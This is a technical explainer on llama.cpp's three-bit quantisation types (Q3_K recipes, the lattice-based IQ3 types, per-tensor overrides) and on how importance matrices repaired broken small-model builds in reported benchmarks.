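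For models with exactly eight experts, such as Mixtral-8x7B, llama.cpp raises `attn_v` and `attn_k` to Q8_0, which adds about 128 MB according to a comment in the code. It also raises `attn_output` to Q5_K in the small and medium recipes but not in the large one, Q3_K_L, which therefore stores `attn_output` with fewer bits than the small recipe does. These exceptions don't apply to newer mixture-of-experts models with a different number of experts.

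The recipes have also changed over the years. For example, the first k-quants used Q5_K for `output`, while the current ones use Q6_K. Kawrakow pointed out during the discussion of his August 2023 changes that a list of tensor types would not fully identify a build, because he had also changed how llama.cpp searched for the scales in Q4_K and Q5_K. Two Q3_K_M builds from different years can therefore have the same tensor types but different codes in their Q4_K and Q5_K tensors.

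### The actual number of bits

File size gives a build's average directly. If quantisation shrinks a 16-bit file by a fraction *r*, the result uses

$$16\,(1 - r)\ \text{bits per weight}$$

Kurt's three files were 77.23%, 75.03% and 73.14% smaller than the original, which works out at 3.64, 4.00 and 4.30 bits per weight. The manual for llama.cpp's quantising command lists 3.6429, 3.9960 and 4.2979 for the same model design.

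Q3_K alone uses 3.44 bits per weight. Q3_K_S averages 0.20 bits more because it stores `output` as Q6_K, which uses 6.56 bits. Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L also use more bits for `attn_v`, `attn_output` and `ffn_down`, which adds another 0.35 and 0.65 bits respectively.

The text of Kurt's paper gives lower figures of about 3.4 bits for Q3_K_S, 3.5 for Q3_K_M and 3.6 for Q3_K_L. The Q3_K_S figure is right for the Q3_K type but not for the whole file, and the figures for Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L are too low by about 0.5 and 0.7 bits. The medium and large builds perform better than the small one because about a third of their weights have more bits. Kurt suggests that details such as block structure and the spacing of the scales explain the difference, but the Q3_K tensors have the same structure in all three builds.

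The averages vary from model to model, as an older edition of llama.cpp's *quantize* shows for Llama 2:

| Recipe | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.85 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 4.19 |

Vocabulary size explains most of the difference between the two smallest models. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has 128,256, so `output` makes up about 2% of the weights in Llama 2 7B and 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect can be much larger in small models that use one tensor for both `token_embd` and `output`. llama.cpp stores the shared tensor as Q6_K. If that tensor contains a fifth of the weights, even a Q3_K_S build averages about 4.1 bits per weight.

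By these averages, three-bit and four-bit builds are less distinct than their names suggest. For Llama-3.1-8B, Q3_K_L at 4.30 bits is closer to Q4_K_S, at 4.67, than to Q3_K_S. A Q2_K build uses 3.16 bits because its recipe stores many tensors as Q3_K or higher. The difference between a three-bit and a four-bit build can be about 0.4 bits per weight (Q3_K_L and Q4_K_S) or 1.25 (Q3_K_S and Q4_K_M).

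### Rows that don't divide by 256

llama.cpp multiplies a tensor by the activations one row at a time, so a super-block can't continue from one row into the next. Q3_K therefore works only when the length of a row is a multiple of 256. The rows of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 or 14,336 weights, and both divide evenly. A row of 896 weights would need three and a half super-blocks.

When a row doesn't fit, llama.cpp switches that tensor to an older type with blocks of 32 weights:

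| Intended type | Bits per weight | Replacement | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_K | 3.44 | Q4_0 | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 4.5 | Q5_0 | 5.5 |
| Q5_K | 5.5 | Q5_1 | 6.0 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | Q8_0 | 8.5 |

If the row length isn't a multiple of 32 either, which is very rare, llama.cpp stores the tensor at 16 bits per weight. People could once compile llama.cpp with super-blocks of 64 weights, which fit more row lengths, but the current Q3_K code supports only super-blocks of 256.

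The replacements mostly affect small models, which have narrower tensors. If every row in a model had 896 weights, its Q3_K_S build would contain no Q3_K tensors and would average more than 4.5 bits per weight, but the metadata would still give the recipe as Q3_K_S. The quantising command prints a warning with the number of tensors it switched, but someone who downloads the build doesn't see it. A good score from such a build is evidence about Q4_0 rather than Q3_K.

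## IQ3 types and mixed-precision recipes

Q3_K rounds each weight separately, while the IQ3 types, llama.cpp's other three-bit family, round four weights together by picking an entry from a fixed table of patterns. *SOTA 3-bit quants* (Kawrakow, 2024) introduced the smallest of them, IQ3_XXS, which uses 3.06 bits per weight, compared with 3.44 for Q3_K.

### Four weights at a time

IQ3_XXS splits each weight into a sign and a magnitude. The magnitude is one of eight odd multiples of the block's scale, from 1 to 15, so there is no zero level. (llama.cpp reads the largest multiple as 15.5 when it runs the model.) Four magnitudes can form 8⁴, or 4,096, patterns, which would take 12 bits to number. IQ3_XXS uses a table of only 256 of them, so each pattern number takes eight bits, or two bits per weight.

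The patterns come from the D4 lattice, the set of all points in four dimensions whose coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. Each pattern is four odd numbers, which always have an even sum, so the lattice excludes none of the 4,096 possible patterns. To choose the 256 in the table, Kawrakow quantised a number of models, collected the patterns that occurred, and picked the 256 that came closest to covering them. Every IQ3_XXS build uses this same table, which is part of llama.cpp, so the model file stores each pattern's number rather than the pattern itself.

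For a block of 32 weights, the count is:

| Part | Number | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern numbers (one per 4 weights) | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Sign codes (one per 8 weights) | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Block scale | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole block | | | 96 |

IQ3_XXS uses exactly three bits per weight, plus a 16-bit scale for each super-block of 256 weights. The scale adds 0.0625 bits per weight, which brings the total to 3.0625.

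Much of the size reduction from Q3_K to IQ3_XXS comes from the scales, which take up 0.19 bits per weight instead of 0.44. However, IQ3_XXS uses larger blocks, so an outlier shares its scale with 31 other weights instead of 15.

To quantise a block, llama.cpp tries 31 starting scales. For each one, it rounds the magnitudes to odd multiples and looks up the resulting patterns in a table. If a pattern isn't there, llama.cpp picks the entry with the smallest weighted error from a prepared list of nearby entries. It then refits the scale, much as it does for Q3_K, and keeps the best result.

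### Seven bits for eight signs

The signs of eight weights have 256 possible combinations, which would normally take eight bits to store. IQ3_XXS allows only the 128 combinations with an even number of minus signs. Seven bits store the first seven signs, and the eighth is whichever sign makes the number of minuses even. This saves four bits over a block of 32 weights, which is enough to store the block's scale.

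If a group of eight original weights has an odd number of minus signs, llama.cpp has to reverse the sign of one weight. It chooses the one with the smallest product of importance and squared value. When signs are random, half of all groups need a reversal, so about one weight in 16 ends up with the wrong sign.

For example, suppose a group has the eight weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.07, 0.22, −0.05, 0.18, −0.26 and 0.09, with equal importance and a scale of 0.028. Three are negative, so llama.cpp makes the one with the smallest magnitude, −0.05, positive. The smallest magnitude it can store is one times the scale, so the weight becomes 0.028, an error of 0.078. With the correct sign, the error would have been 0.022. Reversing the sign does some damage, but the damage is limited because the reversed weight is always one that contributes little.

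### Why a table of patterns can beat separate rounding

The table can leave out rare combinations of magnitudes and use the space for finer distinctions among the common ones. For example, four weights close to the maximum rarely occur together, because most weights in a trained model are small. llama.cpp could instead use the same eight bits to give each of the four weights its own two-bit magnitude. That would also make 256 combinations (4⁴), but some would be nearly useless, and each weight would have only four possible magnitudes.

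*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024), which uses a related lattice in eight dimensions, explains this geometrically. The possible values form a cube when weights are rounded one at a time, but weights with a bell-shaped distribution form something closer to a ball, so the corners of the cube are wasted. In two-bit tests on Llama 2 70B, perplexity was 5.90 when each weight had its own code, 4.41 when four weights shared a code from a D4 table, and 4.16 with the eight-dimensional lattice, compared with 3.12 for the unquantised model. The gain in an IQ3 build may be smaller, because QuIP# first applies a random transformation that gives the weights a bell-shaped distribution, and llama.cpp doesn't.

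More dimensions allow a better fit, but the table grows exponentially with them. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a graphics card can handle an ordinary table quickly only if its pattern numbers have about ten bits or fewer, because 32 copies of each entry have to fit in the card's fastest cache. IQ3_XXS uses eight-bit pattern numbers, and its table takes up 1 KiB. Kawrakow gave the limit on table size as his main reason for choosing D4 over the eight-dimensional lattice, which he considered better in theory.

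Kawrakow also gave up some accuracy by using one table for all models, whereas AQLM, a research method from about the same time, fits its tables to each tensor. AQLM's published three-bit perplexities for Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B were 5.46, 4.83 and 3.36, and Kawrakow measured 5.37, 4.69 and 3.28 with IQ3_XXS. But llama.cpp's perplexities are about 3% lower than those from the researchers' software, so he judged AQLM to be about equal or slightly better. Quantising a 7B model to IQ3_XXS took him a minute and a half on an ordinary processor, while AQLM needs a training run on a graphics card.

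### The cost in speed

Unpacking a Q3_K code takes a few shifts and additions, which a processor can do for many weights at once. Unpacking an IQ3 pattern requires fetching an entry from the table in memory, which graphics cards do well but ordinary processors don't.

Kawrakow ran into the difference while developing a four-bit type. He tried storing two of the attention tensors in each block as IQ3_S, a larger relative of IQ3_XXS, and recorded the generation speeds in the commit notes for llama.cpp's *IQ4_XS*:

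| Hardware | Four-bit only (tokens per second) | With IQ3_S attention tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 Max, processor only | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| AMD Ryzen 7950X processor | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Nvidia graphics card | 133 | 135 |

He dropped the idea, despite its good perplexity for the file size, because changing a small part of the model had reduced speed on the Apple processor by a quarter. Kawrakow describes a later round of tuning in *ggml : IQ3_S improvements*. It raised IQ3_S generation speed from 9.9 to 11.0 tokens per second on an ARM processor. Generation reached 50.3 tokens per second through Metal, Apple's interface to its graphics hardware.

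On suitable hardware, IQ3 models generate text about as fast as Q3_K models. The manual for llama.cpp's quantising command lists 69.3 generated tokens per second for an IQ3_S build of Llama-3.1-8B and 69.8 for a Q3_K_S build, probably measured on a graphics processor. A user whose graphics card holds the whole model can therefore choose between the two families on quality and size alone.

### IQ3_S and the four recipes

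IQ3_S takes up the same space as Q3_K, 110 bytes per super-block. Kawrakow, in *IQ3_S*, called it "a much better alternative to Q3_K". IQ3_S has 512 patterns instead of 256, so each pattern number takes nine bits, and it stores all eight signs, so none has to change. A block of 32 weights uses 72 bits for pattern numbers, 32 for signs and 4 for the scale. With the super-block's scale included, the average is 3.4375 bits per weight.

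Soon afterwards he replaced the table with a better one, which lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B in IQ3_S from 5.165 to 5.134 at a context of 4,096 tokens, compared with 5.372 for IQ3_XXS. Because the table is in llama.cpp's code and not in the model file, later versions should decode IQ3_S files made before the change to the wrong weights.

IQ3_XXS and IQ3_S are names of recipes as well as tensor types. IQ3_XS and IQ3_M are only recipes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rules in llama.cpp's source code produce these mixtures:

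| Tensors | IQ3_XXS | IQ3_XS | IQ3_S | IQ3_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `output` | Q5_K | Q6_K | Q6_K | Q6_K |
| `attn_v` | Q4_K | Q4_K | Q4_K | Q4_K |
| `attn_output` | IQ3_S | IQ3_S | IQ3_S | Q4_K |
| `attn_q` and `attn_k` | IQ2_S | IQ3_XXS | IQ3_S | IQ3_S |
| `ffn_down` | IQ3_XXS | IQ3_S | IQ3_S | IQ3_S; Q4_K in the first four blocks |
| `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up` | IQ3_XXS | IQ3_XXS; IQ3_S in the first and last four blocks | IQ3_S | IQ3_S |
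| `token_embd` | IQ3_S | IQ3_S | IQ3_S | IQ3_S |
| Average bits per weight | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.66 | 3.76 |

The smallest recipe, IQ3_XXS, stores `attn_q` and `attn_k` in a two-bit type, so it isn't three-bit throughout. IQ3_M is only a tenth of a bit per weight larger than IQ3_S, while Q3_K_M is 0.35 bits larger than Q3_K_S. The help text of the quantising command, reproduced in Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page, gives lower figures of 3.06, 3.3, 3.44 and 3.66 bits per weight for IQ3_XXS, IQ3_XS, IQ3_S and IQ3_M. The 3.06 and 3.44 figures are the sizes of those recipes' main tensor types.

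llama.cpp refuses to make an IQ3_XXS or IQ3_XS build of this model without an importance matrix, but it accepts IQ3_S and IQ3_M without one.

### Perplexity against the k-quants

In early 2024 llama.cpp had a gap in its range of sizes. Q2_K had been mostly three-bit until that January, when it became a true two-bit recipe and got much smaller. Kawrakow (2024), in *Add Q3_K_XS*, filled the gap with a recipe between Q2_K and Q3_K_S. Eight days after that recipe joined llama.cpp, IQ3_XXS did too, and it was both smaller and more accurate. His figures for Llama 2 70B were:

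| Recipe | Perplexity | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 4.0039 | 23.71 |
| IQ3_XXS | 3.7268 | 25.17 |
| Q3_K_XS | 3.7808 | 26.31 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6603 | 27.86 |

For all nine models that Kawrakow compared, from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral families, the IQ3_XXS files were 3% to 4% smaller than Q3_K_XS and had 1% to 2% lower perplexity. One llama.cpp user who tested a 34B model concluded that IQ3_XXS made Q3_K_S obsolete as well. The 70B figures don't support that conclusion, because Q3_K_S had lower perplexity there, although it was 2.7 GiB larger.

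These results favour the IQ3 design, but they come from its author, Kawrakow, and from models that few people use now. He took the sample text for the importance matrix from the same Wikipedia dataset as the test text, which probably makes all the builds look better than they are. This matters less for comparing the two families, because both had that advantage. Kawrakow later changed Q3_K_XS to a mixture of IQ3 types, and by April 2026 it was no longer in the list in Debian's manual page.

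### Three-bit types outside llama.cpp

Kawrakow now develops new types in ik_llama.cpp, his fork (a separately maintained copy) of llama.cpp. The fork's three-bit type IQ3_K again gives each weight its own code from 0 to 7. Unlike Q3_K's codes, these stand for unevenly spaced values, which the fork looks up in an eight-byte table. A processor can keep a table that small in a register, where lookups are very fast.

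In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, Kawrakow reports that IQ3_K uses about as many bits as IQ3_S and is about as accurate. On a Ryzen 7950X, it processed prompts 6.45 times as fast as llama.cpp's IQ3_S and generated tokens 2.37 times as fast, though part of the speedup may come from other improvements in the fork. Kawrakow had suspected that the pattern table in llama.cpp's IQ3 types helps partly by preventing the quantiser from fitting a few weights too closely at the expense of more important ones. IQ3_K reached similar accuracy without a pattern table.

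People use IQ3_K for very large models. An IQ3_K build of a model with 744 billion weights averages 3.67 bits per weight and takes up 322 GiB, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Perplexity rose 5.5%, from 2.674 to 2.821. Standard llama.cpp can't run IQ3_K builds, but ik_llama.cpp can run both these and ordinary GGUF builds.

In November 2024 Kawrakow (2024) also drafted trellis types, which use a formula to calculate values from the stored bits, without a table of patterns. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B to these types took 2.5 to 4.5 minutes on a 32-core CPU. At that stage they ran only on Nvidia cards, and he expected them to be slow on CPUs.

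Another fork deals with models whose rows don't divide evenly into super-blocks of 256 weights. For these, llama.cpp replaces every IQ3 type with IQ4_NL, a four-bit type with blocks of 32 weights. *IQ2 NL IQ3 NL Test Models* describes a model with rows of 4,480 weights, in which 90 of the 122 tensors due for quantisation switched type. Even the model's Q2_K build came out at about 4.5 bits per weight. The fork adds a three-bit type with small blocks, IQ3_NL, to get below that size.

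Standard llama.cpp includes none of these three-bit types. Debian's April 2026 list still has the four IQ3 recipes and the three Q3_K ones. Nvidia's NVFP4, a more recent addition, is a four-bit format that richarddd (2026) contributed in *ggml : add NVFP4 quantization type support*.

### Choosing a type for each tensor

Anyone can override the standard recipes. This command starts from IQ3_S but gives more bits to two kinds of tensor:

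```
./llama-quantize --imatrix imatrix.gguf --tensor-type attn_v=q6_k \
  --tensor-type ffn_down=q4_k llama-f16.gguf llama-custom.gguf IQ3_S
```

For Llama-3.1-8B, the result would average about 3.9 bits per weight instead of 3.66, but its metadata would still list the recipe as IQ3_S. The option also accepts search patterns, so a recipe can treat individual blocks differently, and `--tensor-type-file` reads a long list from a file. `--dry-run` calculates the size without quantising the model.

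In the April 2026 source code, llama.cpp ignores the option when the requested type is the recipe's default, and applies its usual rules instead. Asking for `attn_v=q3_k` in a Q3_K_M build therefore still produces Q4_K or Q5_K.

Unsloth publishes many builds of this kind, with "UD" (for Unsloth Dynamic) in the file name. It varies the types by tensor and by model, so a name such as UD-Q3_K_XL indicates a rough size and not a fixed mixture. llama.cpp has no Q3_K_XL recipe. According to the ik_llama.cpp documentation, Unsloth `_XL` files that contain 16-bit floating-point tensors will probably not work in that program.

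Tensor-by-tensor recipes make most sense for mixture-of-experts models. The experts contain nearly all the weights, but each token uses only a few experts, while every token passes through the attention tensors. If the experts hold 95% of the weights, raising everything else from Q3_K to Q8_0 adds only about a quarter of a bit per weight to the model's average. llama.cpp's four-bit recipe MXFP4_MOE uses this principle, storing the experts in a four-bit type and the other quantised tensors as Q8_0. Apart from the rules for models with exactly eight experts, the only special precaution in llama.cpp's three-bit recipes is to leave the small tensors that choose the experts unquantised.

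A recipe can also be based on measurements. *Ling 3.0 tiny Pollard* describes builds of a model with 7.9 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. The publisher measured sensitivity to quantisation and set the number of bits accordingly. Such a recipe has a better basis than a general rule about `attn_v`, but only for the model that was measured.

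## The importance matrix and the failures it repairs

The recipe sets how many bits each tensor gets, while an importance matrix changes how llama.cpp rounds the weights inside a tensor. Using a matrix doesn't make the file larger, and some small models work at three bits only if they were quantised with one.

### From output error to importance

Each row of a tensor multiplies every input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the products. Rounding changes weight number *i* by δᵢ = wᵢ − ŵᵢ, so it changes the row's output by the sum of δᵢxᵢ. The inputs vary from token to token, so a sensible measure of the damage is the average squared change over many tokens:

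$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_i \delta_i x_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \sum_j \delta_i\,\delta_j\,E[x_i x_j]$$

Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, call this by far the most popular objective for quantising weights. It requires the average product of every pair of inputs. A row of `ffn_down` in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 inputs, which makes more than 200 million products. llama.cpp keeps only the terms in which an input is paired with itself:

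$$\sum_i E[x_i^2]\,(w_i - \hat{w}_i)^2$$

The importance matrix holds just one number per input, the average of its square. All the weights in one column of a tensor multiply the same input, so they get the same number.

Suppose two weights, −0.40 and 0.045, share a scale. If their inputs are equally large, the best scale is 0.10, which reproduces the first weight exactly and rounds the second to zero. Now suppose the second weight's input is typically ten times as large as the first's, so that the average squares are 1 and 100. The small weight now has more influence on the output than its size suggests, and a finer scale works better:

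| | Best for equal inputs | Best for average squares of 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Codes | −4 and 0 | −4 and 1 |
| Stored weights | −0.400 and 0 | −0.210 and 0.053 |
| Sum of squared weight errors | 0.0020 | 0.0360 |
| Expected squared output error with the unequal inputs | 0.2025 | 0.0417 |

The finer scale nearly halves the larger weight and makes the plain squared error 18 times as large, but it reduces the expected output error by about 80%.

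That last figure applies when the two inputs are unrelated. Both weight errors in the example have the same sign, so if the second input is always ten times the first, their effects add up and the figure is 0.071. If the second input is always minus ten times the first, the effects partly cancel and the figure is 0.013. The importance matrix is the same in both cases because it doesn't contain the average product of the two inputs.

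GPTQ, a popular quantisation method outside llama.cpp, uses all the products. It rounds a row's weights one after another, adjusting the remaining ones to cancel part of the error so far. At 32 bits per number, the products for one `ffn_down` tensor take up about 820 MB, compared with 57 KB for the average squares.

Ordentlich and Polyanskiy also show that, when inputs are unrelated, an ideal quantiser would use smaller steps for weights with larger inputs. Each weight's step size would be inversely proportional to the root mean square of its input. Q3_K can't do this within a sub-block because all 16 weights share one scale, so the importance matrix can only help llama.cpp find the best compromise.

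### Making and using a matrix

Two commands make a build with an importance matrix:

```
./llama-imatrix -m llama-f16.gguf -f sample.txt -o imatrix.gguf -ngl 99
./llama-quantize --imatrix imatrix.gguf llama-f16.gguf llama-Q3_K_M.gguf Q3_K_M
```

The first program runs the original model on a sample text (`-ngl 99` moves the work to a graphics card). At each matrix multiplication in a block, it squares the inputs and adds them to running totals. It also counts the tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B the result is about 1.2 million numbers, or 5 MB. The program doesn't train the model or check whether the model's predictions for the sample text are right.

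By default, llama.cpp's `llama-imatrix` collects no data for the `output` tensor because, according to its manual, that tensor usually quantises better without a matrix. It also skips `token_embd`. In a mixture-of-experts model, it keeps separate totals for each expert. If the sample text never activates an expert, the program warns that the data is incomplete, and llama.cpp later treats all of that expert's inputs as equally important.

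The averages in the importance matrix come from the original model, whose blocks receive somewhat different inputs from those in the finished build. In a three-bit build, rounding errors in all the earlier blocks alter the inputs to the last block.

`llama-quantize` uses the averages when it searches for scales. For Q3_K, it multiplies each one by a factor that depends on the weight itself:

$$m_i = E[x_i^2]\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w_i^2}$$

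Here σ² is twice the mean squared weight in the super-block. A weight three times the typical size therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as a near-zero weight with the same input. The derivation does not require this factor, so it is probably another of llama.cpp's rules of thumb.

An importance matrix does not give important weights more bits, though many people believe it does. In 2024 bartowski, who publishes many GGUF builds, wrote that he had been "spreading a bit of misinformation" on this point. He had confused llama.cpp with ExLlamaV2, a different program that measures a model and then decides how many bits to use for each part of it.

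The Q3_K recipes choose the same tensor types whether or not an importance matrix is used. A Q3_K_M build is therefore the same size with or without one, which makes the two versions easy to compare fairly. A few of llama.cpp's other recipes change tensor types when a matrix is present. For example, a Q4_0 build made with one stores `ffn_down` as Q4_1 in the first eighth of the transformer blocks.

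llama.cpp requires an importance matrix to make IQ3_XXS, the one-bit and two-bit IQ types, and Q2_K in the small recipe Q2_K_S. Kawrakow added the guard for Q2_K_S in *2-bit quantizations*. The check exempts token embeddings and all three Q3_K recipes.

Until March 2026, the program detected a missing matrix only when it reached the first tensor that needed one, sometimes after hours of work. *llama-quant : fail early on missing imatrix, refactor type selection, code cleanup* (ddh0, 2026) makes the program check every tensor before it starts quantising.

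### Seven builds that solved almost nothing

Because Q3_K is exempt, anyone can make and publish a three-bit build without a matrix and never see a warning. Such builds still worked for most of the models that Patodiya tested. In August 2026, she ran 305 Ollama builds of 35 models, covering every code-capable build of up to 8 GB in 15 model lines. She screened them on 15 easy problems, then ran the suspect builds on all 164 problems of HumanEval+.

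Four of the seven broken builds were of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model from Alibaba, at Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L. The others were a Q2_K build of Phi-3.5-mini and the Q2_K and Q3_K_S builds of Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama Q3_K_S build solved six problems, and the other six builds solved none.

Seven of the 305 builds failed, or 2.3%. All seven were among the 48 builds between Q2_K and Q3_K_L of models with at most four billion weights, where the failure rate was 15%. They came from just three models, so the failures aren't independent, and the rates might be quite different for another set of models.

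The broken builds ran at normal speed and didn't crash. Patodiya asked them for a one-line function that returns the length of a string. The Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced unrelated words until it hit the length limit. The Q3_K_M build was harder to recognise as broken. It introduced the function in mostly fluent English, wrote the opening line and a description of what the function does, then stopped before the body.

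The library's files weren't damaged, and anyone who ran the same commands on the same weights would have produced the same useless files. When Patodiya rebuilt the four Qwen files and the Phi-3.5 file without a matrix, all five rebuilds matched the originals tensor for tensor. The Qwen rebuilds also gave the same answers as the originals to all 15 screening problems.

In the first version of her paper, Patodiya had concluded the opposite. She compared the library's files with bartowski's, which worked, and decided that the library's conversions were defective. But bartowski had used an importance matrix, so the comparison couldn't distinguish a damaged file from a difference in method. Another user suggested that the library's files might have failed because they were made without the matrix.

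Bad builds also get copied. Two uploads on Hugging Face, under unrelated names, are byte-for-byte copies of the broken Phi-3.5 file, and a third has identical tensors. Someone who downloaded one of these to check the Ollama version would have tested the same weights again. Ollama was still serving all five of the rebuilt files, unchanged, in October 2026.

### What the matrix repaired

Patodiya then made the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B builds again with an importance matrix, using the same weights, the same version of llama.cpp and the same tensor types. She made two matrices, one from Wikipedia text and one from Python code. The ranges below cover the builds made with a matrix, and perplexity is on WikiText-2:

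| Build | Problems solved without a matrix | Problems solved with a matrix | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 66,391 | 14.4–14.9 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 920 | 214–217 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 333 | 70.8–72.7 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 373 | about 70 |

For comparison, the 16-bit original has a perplexity of 11.5, and the library's four-bit build solved 132 problems. The matrix turned three useless builds into usable ones, though all three remained clearly worse than the four-bit build. Q3_K_S stayed poor with every matrix Patodiya tried. bartowski's builds, made with his own sample text, solved 104 problems at Q2_K, 81 at Q3_K_M and 77 at Q3_K_L, so the improvement doesn't depend on her choice of text.

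The improvement may not all come from the activation statistics. Supplying any matrix also makes llama.cpp try 19 starting scales for each sub-block instead of one, and that alone might help. A build with a matrix that gave every input the same importance would separate the two effects, but Patodiya doesn't report one.

Phi-3.5-mini improved less. Replacing the older mixture of types with llama.cpp's current one raised its Q2_K build from 0 to 21 problems solved, and adding a matrix raised it to 37. A matrix can also help when the build without one seems fine. At Q3_K_M, it raised the score from 61 to 76, about the same as the library's four-bit build, which solved 74. At Q3_K_S, the score rose from 35 to 46, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

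An importance matrix doesn't fix every model. Unsloth's builds of Llama-3.2-1B were made with one and still solved only one of the 15 easy problems at Q2_K and four at Q3_K_S. Patodiya didn't rebuild this model, whose weights are behind a licence agreement, so she couldn't tell whether the model or the quantisation recipe caused the failures.

Not every small model needs a matrix. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B belongs to the same family as the 3B model and has half as many weights. The library's builds of it, also made without a matrix, solved 13 of the 15 easy problems at Q2_K and all 15 at each of the Q3_K levels. Adding a matrix didn't raise any of these scores and lowered three of them by one. The easy problems may not show all the damage, because on 49 other problems the Q2_K build solved 10 and a Q4_0 build solved 28. Still, quantising without a matrix disabled the 3B model but not the 1.5B model,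 and nobody has explained why.

File size doesn't explain the failure either. The library's Q4_0 build of the 3B model is 1.8 GB, hardly larger than the broken Q3_K_L build at 1.7 GB. It was also made without a matrix but solved all 15 easy problems.

### Why did Q2_K do better than Q3_K?

With a matrix, the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved more problems than any Q3_K build that Patodiya made, and its perplexity was at most about a fifth of theirs. This is the reverse of the expected order, because the Q3_K builds are larger and have more possible values for each weight. Phi-3.5-mini followed the expected order, with a perplexity of 10.4 for Q2_K, 8.9 for Q3_K_S and 7.7 for Q3_K_M. Patodiya didn't find the cause of the Qwen result.

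For this model, the Q2_K recipe already stores `attn_output` and `ffn_down` as Q3_K and `attn_v` as Q4_K. Q3_K_M gives the first two more bits and `attn_v` at least as many, so its extra damage probably comes from `attn_q`, `attn_k`, `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up`, which change from the Q2_K type to the Q3_K type.

Unlike Q3_K, Q2_K stores an offset for each sub-block. If some of these tensors have many sub-blocks whose weights are mostly on one side of zero, the offset might help more than Q3_K's extra bit. This is only a guess, and Q4_0 working without an offset is some evidence against it. An easy test would be to use `--tensor-type` to switch one kind of tensor at a time from Q3_K to Q2_K.

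Results like these can mislead researchers who download a ready-made build and treat its score as a measure of what two or three bits can do. Patodiya gives the example of *SynConfRoute*, a study of code completion that measured 0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at Q2_K through Ollama, blamed the low precision, and recommended Q4_K_M for models of this size or larger. With a matrix, the same type solved about two-thirds of HumanEval+. (She hasn't confirmed which file that study used.)

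### Choosing the sample text

An importance matrix depends on the text used to make it, and people disagree about what that text should be. Qwen's guide to quantising its models, *llama.cpp*, advises people to choose text from the domain where they will use the model. In *What text do you use to make the imatrix for your uploads?*, one uploader said they used a private text that included a shared collection of mixed snippets, and mentioned others who used Wikipedia extracts or random tokens.

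People tried making the matrix from random tokens because they worried about over-fitting. In *Using the new gguf quant method may result in a worse overall*, TheYuriLover argued that a matrix made from one style of text would preserve that style but make the model worse at everything else. The argument is reasonable, but TheYuriLover did not include a test.

Patodiya's two matrices, one made from Wikipedia text and the other from Python code, provide a small test of over-fitting. If over-fitting were severe, each matrix should do much better on its own kind of text. But their perplexities on WikiText-2 were within 4% of each other, and at Q3_K_M the code matrix gave a slightly lower perplexity (70.8 against 72.7). Builds made with the code matrix did solve 6 to 13 more programming problems at each level, which fits Qwen's advice. But both matrices repaired the same builds, and using either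 one made far more difference than which text it came from.

This makes sense because the matrix records only one average per input. Most tensors in the 3B model have 2,048 inputs. The Wikipedia matrix came from 100 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 51,000 tokens, which is plenty for estimating 2,048 averages. The inputs that are large in one kind of text are probably often large in others too.

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, tested whether an importance matrix over-fits to the language of its sample text. They removed the non-English parts of bartowski's sample text and had a language model translate the rest into Norwegian and Malayalam. They used the matrices from these three versions to make small-recipe builds of Llama 3.3 70B at four, three and two bits, and tested the builds on English and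 Norwegian versions of MixEval, a set of general questions.

The Norwegian matrix didn't significantly improve answers in Norwegian, and the Malayalam matrix didn't significantly worsen answers in English or Norwegian. On multiple-choice questions, no difference was close to significant (the lowest *p*-value was 0.24). On free-form questions in English, the two-bit builds made with the Norwegian and Malayalam matrices differed from the English one at the 5% threshold, but not after correcting for the 12 comparisons.

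Borgersen and Goodwin describe the matrix as allotting bits to weights, the mistake bartowski had corrected, but this doesn't affect their experiment. A more serious limitation is that they used a 70-billion-weight model, whose scores fell only slightly with fewer bits. That left little damage to repair, so even a real difference between sample texts would be hard to detect. They also made no build without a matrix, so their results don't show how much any of the three matrices helped.

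Outside GGUF, the language of the sample text seems to matter more. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) tested GPTQ and AWQ on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using samples in English, French, Swahili, Chinese, isiXhosa and a multilingual mixture. AWQ rescales weights before rounding to reduce the error in the important ones. In one comparison, perplexity was 14.88 with English text and 14.64 with the mixture, and elsewhere the advantage over English reached 3.52 points. GPTQ may be more prone to over-fitting than llama.cpp because it uses its sample to estimate the products of millions of pairs of inputs.

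For a model meant mainly for one language, including that language in the sample is an easy precaution. *Bielik 7B v0.1* (2024), a paper on a Polish model, used a Polish and English sample with an emphasis on Polish. Builds with a matrix beat those without one on Polish tests at every level from Q8_0 to Q2_K, including Q3_K_M, and the advantage grew as the number of bits fell. The comparison didn't include an English-only matrix, so the gain may have little to do with the Polish text.

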